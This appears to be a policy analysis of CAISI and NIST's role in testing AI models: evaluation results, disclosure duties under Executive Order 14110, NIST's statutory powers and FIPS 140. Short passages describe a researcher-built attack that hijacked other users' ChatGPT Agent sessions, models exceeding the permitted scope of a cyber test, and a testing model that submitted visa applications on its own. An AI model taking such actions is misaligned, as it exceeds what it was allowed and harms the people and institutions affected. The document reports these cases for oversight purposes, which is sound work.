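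GLM-5.2 earned about 21% of the available points on ExploitBench in July 2026. Later that month, NIST and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. NIST does not explain why GLM-5.2's score differs between the two reports. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

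The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalize actions that would set off alarms, so success there is weaker evidence that the model could attack well-protected targets.

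These reports also contain most of the Center's recent public data on American models, which serve as comparisons. For instance, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench with its system-level safeguards off. Readers can see from such figures how American models rank, but they learn little about any flaws the Center found in them before release. The Center can test and criticize an open-weight model without anyone's consent, but its access to unreleased American models depends on companies that might resent a damaging report. The public therefore gets the most detail about the developers over which the US government has the least influence.

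### What OpenAI and Anthropic say the Center found

The best public evidence that the Center finds flaws in American products comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work done under its voluntary agreements. A summary of that post, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), reports that the Center found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users. The Center's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

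CyberScoop, a cybersecurity publication, adds that OpenAI's engineers at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because of other protections. The Center's researchers showed otherwise by combining them with a known hijacking technique, which let them take over another user's agent.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* is less specific about the flaws. It reports that both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and preventing jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen its protections, but it credits the two institutes together, so the Center's own contribution is hard to judge.

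NIST cites both companies' posts as evidence of "concrete security improvements." All three organizations benefit from presenting the work as a success, and the companies could leave out problems they had not fixed. OpenAI's account is still fairly credible, because a company gains little by inventing a flaw that let attackers take over its users' agents.

### Forty evaluations and a halt in publication

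NIST said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it did not list the models or separate tests done before release from those done after. The Center had published only about five reports on particular models by then, so most of its work was not public.

In June, administration officials including Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, reportedly told the Center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Internal testing continued. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same people said White House officials had made the Center remove its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

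Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model evaluation. Others in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work that the Center was already doing. Security may be a good reason to withhold details of a model's hacking ability, but it does not justify withholding every assessment. Budd pointed out in his letter that the Center's reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

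The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports both came out in July, so the halt was shorter or narrower than it first appeared. The administration may have lifted the instruction or made an exception for Chinese models, but it has not said which.

Congress continued to ask questions. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. He asked for answers by September 1 on why the Center had been blocked from publishing assessments and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The AI Action Plan had specifically called for such tests, and the Center's 2025 reports included them. For example, the Center found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

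The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, released on May 1, no longer included propaganda results, so the halt reportedly ordered in June cannot be the original reason for leaving them out.

No report from the Center on tests of a particular model has come to light since the one on Kimi K3 in July, but the Center has continued to issue guidance. On November 24, for instance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring how much AI models help their users. The Associated Press reported in November that the Center had stopped publishing its research, which seems accurate for test results on particular models but is too broad as a description of all its work.

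The company Scale AI, one of the Center's partners, has published some results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale developed with the Center and released in October. The questions concern knowledge that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when models recognized a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it.

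### Would money or legal authority help more?

The UK's AI Security Institute also lacks direct regulatory powers but has several times the Center's money and staff, so it gives some idea of what a voluntary tester can achieve with more resources. Transformer looked at OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety test reports for their 2026 models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the Center.

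The British institute has gained deep access without compelling companies to provide it. From May to August 2025, it worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse, and CyberScoop reports that the company gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards. The relationship was still active a year later. OpenAI says that on August 3, 2026, the institute told it that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope of a routine cyber test. The test had begun nine days earlier.

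More money and staff probably explain part of the difference. But the Center's annual appropriation was also $10 million when it found the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities in 2025, so a small budget cannot fully explain its absence from the companies' 2026 documents. The Center's loss of standing with the White House may have contributed. The Center may also have found flaws that the companies did not credit or that remain classified.

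Legal authority matters more for what happens after a test. When the Commerce Department, the Center's parent, used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Center appears to have tested the model in question days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer concludes that those evaluations had little influence on the decision. The department had the legal power to act, but nothing required it to consider the Center's findings.

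Britain's institute has gained influence in other ways. Its work feeds into regulation, it cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The Center could probably gain similar influence without new power over companies if the White House wanted to listen to it. More money would probably help it find more flaws. But neither influence nor money would guarantee access to an unreleased model if its developer refused to share it, so the government would need a legal power to compel access.

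## What does a duty to disclose evaluation results require?

No known federal rule requires an AI developer to send its evaluation results to NIST. The federal government appears to have required developers to report such results only once, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Even then, companies reported to another part of the Commerce Department, and NIST's job was to write guidance on testing. Some states and the European Union have their own disclosure laws.

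### What reaches the government today

Under the voluntary agreements, companies give the Center access to their models, and the Center's staff run their own tests. The public announcements include no commitment by companies to share the results of their internal tests, but the agreements themselves are unpublished and may require it.

The August framework for testing hacking ability is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether participants must share their own results. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face "more probing questions" about their red-teaming, which a company can avoid by not participating. Under the White House Accord, a committee of a company's own board will judge whether the company has kept its commitments, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

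The closest thing to a federal reporting duty concerns incidents. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The Super Intelligence Force responded that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents, and called this a national security obligation. The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting a week later. Emil Michael, one of the Force's leaders, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

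Even an enforceable version of this duty would not cover most evaluation results, because it applies only to incidents. A company would have to report that its model broke out of a test environment, but not that its model scored very high on a hacking test.

Congress could go further. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members that would require the largest developers to test for serious risks, publish reports on new models and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*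 (2026) that it is still unclear what form Congress's work on AI will take. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from certain AI companies. The order instructed the Secretary, so companies had no duty to report until the department acted on it.

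The duty covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to be good at such tasks. A model with these abilities counted even if it had safeguards that made it refuse, for example, to help with weapons.

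It is hard to apply that definition to a model before testing it. The order therefore used computing power as a stand-in until the Secretary set other technical conditions:

| What a company had | Threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data center | A theoretical 10²⁰ operations per second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

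An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs take longer because they are less efficient. In September 2024, the Commerce Department still believed that no models in use, or almost none, exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the duty mostly concerned models that companies were building or planning.

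Companies whose models exceeded a threshold had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, and how those weights were protected. Finally, they had to report the model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST," along with any steps they had taken to improve safety.

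A separate section of the order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to establish guidelines to help developers do red-team testing. The order did not require developers to send their results to NIST.

A company could have read "based on guidance" in two ways. Under the first, companies had to test as NIST advised and report the results. Under the second, they had to report only the results of tests that followed NIST's guidance, so a company using its own methods could claim to have nothing to report. The order required the Secretary to collect information but did not require companies to run any test, which favors the second, narrower reading. But a reporting duty that companies could escape by ignoring NIST would have been nearly useless, and the drafters probably expected large developers to follow the guidance.

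The order avoided this problem for the period before NIST's guidance existed. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing that they had "conducted" on four subjects:

- making it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- finding software vulnerabilities and building exploits for them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
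- self-replication or propagation, meaning a model's ability to copy or spread itself

This interim rule covered tests done by any method, good or bad. It also allowed the company to skip testing on all four subjects and so have no results to report. The order did not say how much detail counted as "results," so a company could arguably have sent a score without the transcripts behind it.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the duty into effect, relying on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for its power to demand information from companies. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Boak (2024) reported the new requirement three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

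### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS then tried to make the one-time survey a regular one. Its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and anyone else in the United States. But BIS thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources.

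A company would have had to notify BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The notification itself would have contained no test results. BIS would have asked for those afterward, on this timetable:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of current and planned activities | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
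| Answer BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correct an incomplete notification or answer | 14 days after BIS gives notice |
| Answer questions that clarify earlier answers | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| Confirm that there is nothing new to notify | Each quarter, for seven quarters after the last notification |

The rule would have required BIS to ask about the same three subjects as the order and for any other information on safety, reliability or national security risks. BIS could also have added its own questions.

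The rule did not tie reporting to a model's release. A company that answered BIS's questions in mid-May and finished a biology test a week later might not have had to report the result until mid-August, and it could have released the model in the meantime.

BIS also dropped the words "based on guidance" from the item on red-teaming, and the text of the proposed regulation did not mention NIST. The proposal's introduction repeated the four subjects from the interim rule and referred to tests that a company "has conducted." NIST's deadline for the guidance had passed about seven weeks earlier, so BIS may have decided not to make the reporting duty depend on that guidance. The change removed the ambiguity in the order, and the proposed duty was simply to disclose tests already done.

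The paperwork would have been light. BIS estimated 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies, which is roughly two months of one employee's time. A serious evaluation takes far more work than that, so the paperwork would not have been a major reason to test less.

BIS accepted comments until October 11, 2024, and apparently never issued a final rule. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* (2024), a page on an unofficial site that tracks federal regulations, lists only the proposal. The site could have missed a document, but BIS had little reason to finish the rule after Trump revoked the underlying order on January 20, 2025.

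### Who could have read the reports

The public would not have seen any of the results. BIS promised to treat everything companies submitted as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. That section bars the government from disclosing such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. The same protection covered answers to the January 2024 survey, so outsiders cannot check what companies reported or whether the survey changed how they tested.

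There were good reasons for this secrecy. A report on a model's ability to build exploits could help an attacker, and a description of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Congressional Research Service similarly warned, in discussing Trump's 2026 order, that concentrating model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

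But secrecy also limits what a disclosure duty can achieve, because customers, investors and independent researchers cannot respond to results they never see. The proposed rule did not give NIST a right to see the reports either, even though NIST housed the government's specialists in testing advanced models. BIS might have asked those specialists for help, but the rule did not require it to.

### One company under three kinds of duty

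Suppose a company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It has thoroughly tested the model's hacking ability and run a brief biology test of 20 questions, in which the model gave no dangerous help. It has not tested autonomy, such as whether the model can copy itself to another computer. The kind of duty the law imposes determines what the company must do next.

| Kind of duty | Cyber test | Brief biology test | Untested autonomy |
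|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose tests done | Report the results | Report the results | No results to report |
| Test against guidance | Check that the test follows the guidance, then report | Defend the test as adequate or do a better one | Run a test of the company's choice, if the guidance covers autonomy |
| Run named tests | Run the named test, unless the company already has | Run the named test | Run the named test, if the list includes one |

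A duty to disclose only the tests a company has run is the easiest to meet. The interim rule in Biden's order imposed this kind of duty, so the company would have reported its cyber and biology results and nothing on self-replication. The proposed BIS rule would have produced much the same report, except that BIS could have asked directly whether the company had tested for self-replication, and a truthful "no" would have been a complete answer.

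The biology result could mislead a reader who saw only the score. If the questions are a fair sample and the answers are independent, a model that gives dangerous help on 14% of such questions has about a 5% chance of giving none on a 20-question test. If a model gave none on a 500-question test, the same reasoning would rule out rates above about 0.6%. The company would report 0% either way, so a reader needs the number of questions as well as the score. BIS said it needed information about how companies had tested their models, which suggests it would have asked for such details, but the proposed rule did not list them.

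A company with a duty to test against guidance can no longer omit autonomy tests if the guidance covers autonomy. It still chooses the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, and can argue that 20 biology questions are enough. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how specific the guidance is and whether anyone with technical knowledge checks the company's work. Biden's order would have imposed this kind of duty under the broader reading of "based on guidance".

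A duty to run named tests leaves the least room for argument. If the government names a biology test with 500 questions and ten attempts at each, the company must run that test. A company that has already run its own thorough cyber test may have to run another, because only the listed test counts. Named tests can also become outdated, and a company can meet the duty while ignoring a danger that the list omits. Neither Biden's order nor the BIS proposal named any particular test.

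### Does disclosure lead to better testing?

Supporters of disclosure can argue that it improves testing even when the law lets companies choose their tests, partly because officials can compare the companies' reports. With reports from at most 15 companies, an official at BIS could easily have noticed if one had not tested for self-replication while the others had. Comparing scores would have been much harder, because companies test in different ways. The Center and DeepSeek, for example, disagreed widely about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier.

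Disclosure can also embarrass a company into doing better, but only if someone outside the government sees the results. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Car buyers can use those results because the agency runs the tests itself and tests every car the same way. The comparison therefore supports public testing by the government more than private collection of companies' own results.

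Liability gives companies another strong reason to fix the serious flaws they report to the government. Each report is a dated record of what the company knew. If someone later used the model to attack a hospital, the report could be evidence that the company had ignored a warning.

The same record gives a company a reason not to look for flaws in the first place. Suppose that knowing the result of an autonomy test is worth *B* to the company and that the test costs *c*. With no disclosure duty, the company gains from testing if *B* > *c*. Now suppose it must report what it finds, that there is a probability *p* of a damaging result, and that reporting such a result would cost it *D* in delays, lost business or legal trouble. It now gains from testing only if

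*B* > *c* + *pD*

If a company can leave a subject blank at no cost, the duty makes testing less attractive. If a blank costs the company *N*, for example because officials ask awkward questions or customers assume the worst, the condition becomes

*B* + *N* > *c* + *pD*

The duty then encourages testing only when *N* exceeds *pD*. If a company sees a 10% chance of a result that would cost it $50 million, disclosure has an expected cost of $5 million, so a blank would have to cost the company more than that. This calculation treats *B* as fixed, although a company may also gain from showing a good result to customers or regulators.

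Confidentiality lowers *D*, because it protects a company from public embarrassment over a bad result, but it also lowers *N*, because it hides the blanks. Under the BIS proposal, *D* might still have been large, because companies would have reported dangerous capabilities to the bureau that administers export controls. The risk of such controls looks more serious after the Commerce Department used them to block two of Anthropic's models in 2026.

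There is little direct evidence on how companies respond. Anthropic's visa incident hints at the consequences disclosure can have, though it is only one case and concerned an incident rather than a test score. The company reported the problem to the State Department and published its own account the next day. Stan reported that the Force's leaders then publicly warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". A company might conclude that it is safer not to look for problems. But it might also conclude that reporting late is dangerous, since the model had submitted most of the applications in August and Anthropic reported them in October.

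The argument that disclosure discourages testing is stronger when a duty covers only the tests a company has chosen to run. The interim rule in Biden's order had this weakness, because a company that had not tested its model for autonomy had less to explain than one with a worrying result. A better duty would list the important subjects and require companies to state which ones they had not tested and why. BIS could have asked companies those questions under its proposed rule without requiring them to run any tests.

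## Can NIST order a company to run a particular test?

NIST has no legal power to make an AI company run a test, whether NIST or the company designed it. The two statutes that define most of its AI work let it devise tests, recommend them, and run them on models that companies agree to share. A NIST test can become mandatory if a body with more authority adopts it. This has happened with encryption products, and federal purchasing could have a similar but narrow effect on AI.

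### What the statutes allow

NIST's basic law, section 272 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, establishes it as a laboratory and lists 13 functions, with verbs such as "assist," "develop," "cooperate" and "advise." NIST may, for example, develop methods for testing equipment and systems, and may test and certify measuring apparatus. The testing provisions cover tests that NIST designs or performs, and none of them lets NIST make another organization perform one.

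The section gives NIST no power to write binding rules for AI companies, inspect their offices, subpoena their documents or fine them. The word "voluntary" appears repeatedly in its provisions on standards, including those for software security, cloud computing and privacy. "Inspection" appears only in a clause about helping states make their weights and measures laws uniform.

The section's broad clauses don't seem to let NIST order a company to run a test. One, near the top, authorizes the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to take "all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the law's purposes. Those purposes include the listed functions, and it is hard to see how ordering a company to run a test would count as assisting or advising it. Another clause lets NIST undertake other activities, but only if they are "similar" to those on the list.

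Congress was more explicit about cybersecurity. In 2014 it told NIST to support voluntary standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, and said that NIST "shall not prescribe or otherwise require" specific solutions or products. This ban applies only to that program, so it does not settle what NIST may do about AI, but it shows that Congress considered the possibility of NIST giving orders to industry and rejected it.

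The AI provision, section 278h-1 of the same title of the U.S. Code, took effect in January 2021. Under it, NIST "shall" advance collaborative frameworks and support the development of technical standards, including standards for testing AI systems for bias. This duty applies to NIST, not to companies. The director "may" support work on "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks," the closest the section comes to describing the Center's evaluations. The section also required NIST to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" for AI, which NIST published in January 2023.

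In 2022 Congress gave NIST the power to set up testbeds (shared facilities for experiments) to study how AI systems fail or come under attack. The provision does not require any company to bring a model to a testbed.

Both statutes let NIST sign contracts, including cooperative research agreements. If a company promised in a contract to run a particular test, NIST could therefore have an enforceable right to that test. The Center's unpublished agreements with developers might contain such promises, but NIST can gain this right only if the company agrees.

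### NIST's stronger powers over collapsed buildings

Congress has given NIST compulsory powers in another field, building safety. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, NIST's director can send a team to investigate a building failure. According to the U.S. Code, team members can enter the site after showing their credentials and written notice of their authority. They can inspect design, construction and maintenance records, and they can test pieces of the building and take them away.

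The director can also subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States. If someone disobeys, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish failure to obey its order as contempt.

The AI provision has nothing like this. When Congress wanted NIST to enter property and demand evidence, it spelled out who could do so, when, and which court would enforce the demand. A statute about supporting voluntary standards is unlikely to grant the same powers over AI companies by implication.

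Even the construction law gives NIST no authority "to require the adoption of building standards, codes, or practices" (15 U.S.C. § 7312). NIST can find out why a building fell, but someone else must decide whether to change the building code.

| Power | Over AI companies | In a building-failure investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Enter property and inspect records | Only with consent | Yes |
| Subpoena witnesses and evidence | No | Yes, with enforcement by a court |
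| Run its own tests | Yes, on models it can obtain | Yes, on parts of the building |
| Require others to adopt a standard or practice | No | No |

Congress could copy this law for AI. If a model broke into a hospital's network, for instance, NIST could subpoena the developer's test records and examine the model. Developers would probably keep better records as a result, but the investigation would come too late to improve the tests they ran before release, and the law would not let NIST choose those tests.

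### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

NIST's documents become obligatory in three main ways, and in each of them the compulsion comes from somebody else.

The first is adoption by a regulator or legislature. When NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, AIwire (2023) predicted that it would probably never have the force of law, and it still has none of its own. But Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* (Future of Privacy Forum) describes state statutes that now point AI developers and users toward the framework. A company may then have a legal reason to follow a document that NIST wrote as advice.

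A contract can also make a NIST guideline binding. For example, a hospital buying an AI system could require the seller to follow one, and the seller would then owe that duty to the hospital. NIST would not be a party to the contract and could not enforce it.

The third route is a law that imposes NIST's standards on federal agencies. NIST develops security standards for federal information systems and sends them to the Commerce Secretary, with recommendations on how far to make them "compulsory and binding," in the words of the U.S. Code. The Secretary decides, and the President can change or reject the decision. Under section 11331 of title 40 of the U.S. Code, the standards apply to systems that agencies use or operate and to systems that contractors run for them. They do not apply to national security systems, which have separate rules.

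The Commerce Secretary could probably use this power for AI without a new law. If an agency used a model to process benefit claims, the model would be part of a federal information system, and a standard could require particular security tests before the agency relied on it. But the standard would have to serve the security or efficiency of federal systems. A test of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon would be much harder to justify on those grounds, although a test for resistance to hijacking would easily qualify.

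Congress could also act directly. Representative Ted Lieu's bill, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would make agencies apply NIST's framework to their own use of AI. The duty would fall on the agencies, although they might pass some of it on to their suppliers.

### FIPS 140, a NIST test that companies cannot easily avoid

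The best example of NIST's indirect power is Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140, which covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data inside products such as phones, routers and cloud services. The current version, FIPS 140-3, incorporates an international document that specifies how to test a module. According to the standard's 2019 Federal Register notice, that document is based on the test requirements for the previous American version.

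NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes how the standard works in practice. NIST runs the program with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. A company that wants a certificate goes through four steps:

1. It hires an independent laboratory that a NIST program has accredited, and pays the laboratory's fee.
2. The laboratory tests the module against the standard and submits a report.
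3. Government reviewers check the report and send questions back to the laboratory or the company.
4. If the module passes, it goes on a public list of active certificates, normally for five years.

No law requires a company to do any of this. The pressure to do it comes from a rule for federal agencies that "if cryptography is required, then it must be validated." NIST treats data protected by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. A company can sell such a module to the public, but a federal agency that needs encryption cannot use it.

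The rule has had a large effect. In mid-November 2026, NIST listed 754 active certificates, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among the holders. The number was above 1,000 earlier in the year and probably fell because certificates under the previous version of the standard lost their active status on September 21. Agencies can keep using those older modules in existing systems, but NIST advises against including them in new purchases.

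The certificate also seems to have value outside the federal market. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for November 30 includes modules from Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision, two Chinese companies that are not obvious suppliers to American agencies, so presumably some of their other customers want the certificate.

FIPS 140 also has weaknesses. NIST warns that a seller can call its product "compliant" because it believes the product meets the standard, with no independent test. Validation also does not check whether a product uses its validated module correctly. NIST advises buyers to get a signed letter from the seller and compare it with the public list, including the version number. If someone reports a technical problem with a validated module, the laboratory and the government reviewers investigate, and they can remove the certificate from the active list.

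The process is also slow. NIST acknowledges that parts of it are manual, that its timelines often don't fit companies' release schedules, and that backlogs are a continuing risk. On November 30, the program had 181 modules in process. One SK hynix storage drive had been awaiting review since August 2025, though that may not be NIST's fault, because review doesn't start until the laboratory has paid a fee.

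### Could federal purchasing do the same for AI?

The Center took a step in this direction on March 18, 2026, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the Center will help GSA evaluate models on USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and use AI tools. The two will also develop guidelines for assessing a model before an agency deploys it, and tools for measuring its performance afterwards.

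In June, Bordoloi (2026) reported in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* that more than 25 agencies were using USAi and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. A test that GSA required for every model on the platform would therefore matter to any company hoping to sell AI to the government.

But NIST's announcement mentions no such requirement. According to MeriTalk, the Center will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing itself. The government is therefore improving the tests it uses as a customer, without requiring sellers to run any particular evaluation. GSA also presents the partnership as a way to help agencies adopt AI faster, which is a different aim from keeping untested models out.

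To make the memorandum work like FIPS 140, the government would need to add a standard with specified tests, someone to run them, and a rule barring agencies from buying uncertified models. The Commerce Secretary could probably issue the rule for security tests, and GSA might be able to impose one through its contracts. The tests would be harder to write because AI models differ from encryption modules.

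An encryption module built to pass the FIPS 140 tests is roughly what the government wants, because the tests check for the features that make encryption secure. But a model trained to pass a published safety test may behave no better on questions outside the test. An AI standard would therefore need private or changing tasks, like some of those the Center already uses. It would also need to specify the amount of elicitation, including the number of attempts.

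Speed would be another difficulty. The Center finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, so a small team can test one model quickly. A certification program would have to add laboratory reports, government review and retesting after updates. If the program were as slow as FIPS 140, a company might replace a model before it was certified.

### What purchasing cannot reach

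A purchasing rule affects only companies that want to sell to the government, so it would not affect a developer that sells only to consumers or one that gives its model away for anyone to download. Its effect also depends on how much a company values federal business. Microsoft, which sells many other products to agencies, could value that business highly, while a start-up with no government customers could value it very little.

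The government can also weaken its own leverage. The Pentagon may have done so when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, because a company that expects agencies to avoid its products has less reason to pay for tests that only agencies require.

Even a company willing to sell to agencies would normally have to test only the models it sells them. It could offer agencies an older, certified model while releasing a more capable one to the public without the same tests. Models that a company uses only internally would also not be covered. A contract could require a seller to test all its models, but companies would probably resist this, and nothing in the announced memorandum suggests such a requirement.

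Finally, buyers worry about different risks than the public does. GSA and the Center plan to evaluate performance, security and functionality in agencies' everyday work. An agency buying a tool to summarize documents needs to know whether the summaries are accurate and whether an outsider could hijack the tool, but it has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. Purchasing could improve tests for reliability and security a lot without doing much about the dangers at the top of the Center's mission list.

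### Should NIST stay out of regulation?

One argument for leaving NIST without compulsory powers is that companies are more candid with an agency that cannot punish them. Congress accepted a version of this argument in NIST's basic law. When companies share information with NIST for its work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, no federal, state, tribal or local agency may use that information to regulate anyone.

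But that protection covers only the cyber risk program, so an AI company that gives the Center an unreleased model probably cannot rely on it. The Center is also part of the department that used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, so developers already take some regulatory risk when they cooperate. The argument from candor would be stronger if Congress extended the same protection to AI evaluations.

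Enforcement powers could also hurt NIST's technical reputation. Engineers from competing companies help write its standards partly because NIST doesn't bring enforcement cases against them. Andrew Burt, a lawyer and co-founder of the law firm BNH.ai, told the trade publication Datanami in a 2023 interview on AIwire that being "voluntary, not regulatory" was part of the AI framework's advantage. If NIST could fine companies, they might send lawyers to its meetings instead of engineers, and any choice of benchmark could lead to a lawsuit.

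Companies sometimes act on advice they are not required to follow. Without a legal order, OpenAI promptly fixed the flaws that the Center found in ChatGPT Agent, though it had an obvious interest in protecting its users. Critics say voluntary advice has little effect, and they are right when a test is expensive, might delay a release, or concerns harm to people who are not the company's customers. A testing duty would matter most in those cases.

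FIPS 140 suggests that the government can compel testing without giving up candor from companies. NIST writes the requirements and checks the laboratories' reports. The legal duty falls on federal agencies, but companies submit their products for testing because agencies must reject any module without a certificate. An AI version that covered public releases would need a body with the power to block the release of an untested model, and NIST's current statutes do not give it that power.

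## Could the President or another agency order the tests instead?

No federal statute clearly allows the President or any agency to order an AI company to run a particular test, but two laws come close. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies, which probably includes the results of tests they have already run. Export control law gave the Commerce Department a way to cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the department can use the power to block a model to bargain for tests. Executive Order 14409 adds nothing to these powers, because its testing framework is voluntary.

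### What the Defense Production Act lets the government demand

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." He can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defense. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

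The government often uses the Act for surveys. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department's BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out which costs and delays are holding back 3D printing in the defense industry. Newsroom America lists the survey under the Act. Companies can answer such surveys largely from what they already know. President Biden's 2023 order used the same power to collect AI companies' test results.

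It is much less clear whether the government can demand information that does not exist yet. The answer probably depends on how much new work a demand involves:

| Demand | What the company must do | Support in section 705 |
|---|---|---|
| Send the results of your hacking tests | Hand over existing records | Strong, if the demand serves national defense |
| State whether you tested for self-replication | Answer a question | Strong, on the same condition |
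| Count the successful attacks in your past tests | Work out a new figure from existing records | Fairly strong, because the section covers reports as well as records |
| Ask the model 500 biology questions, ten times each | Run an experiment and report the result | Weak |

The government could argue that the last demand differs from the third only in degree, since writing any report creates something new. It could cite *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand that a salt producer write new reports on how it was obeying an earlier order. The Court held that such a demand is valid if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite, and seeks reasonably relevant information.

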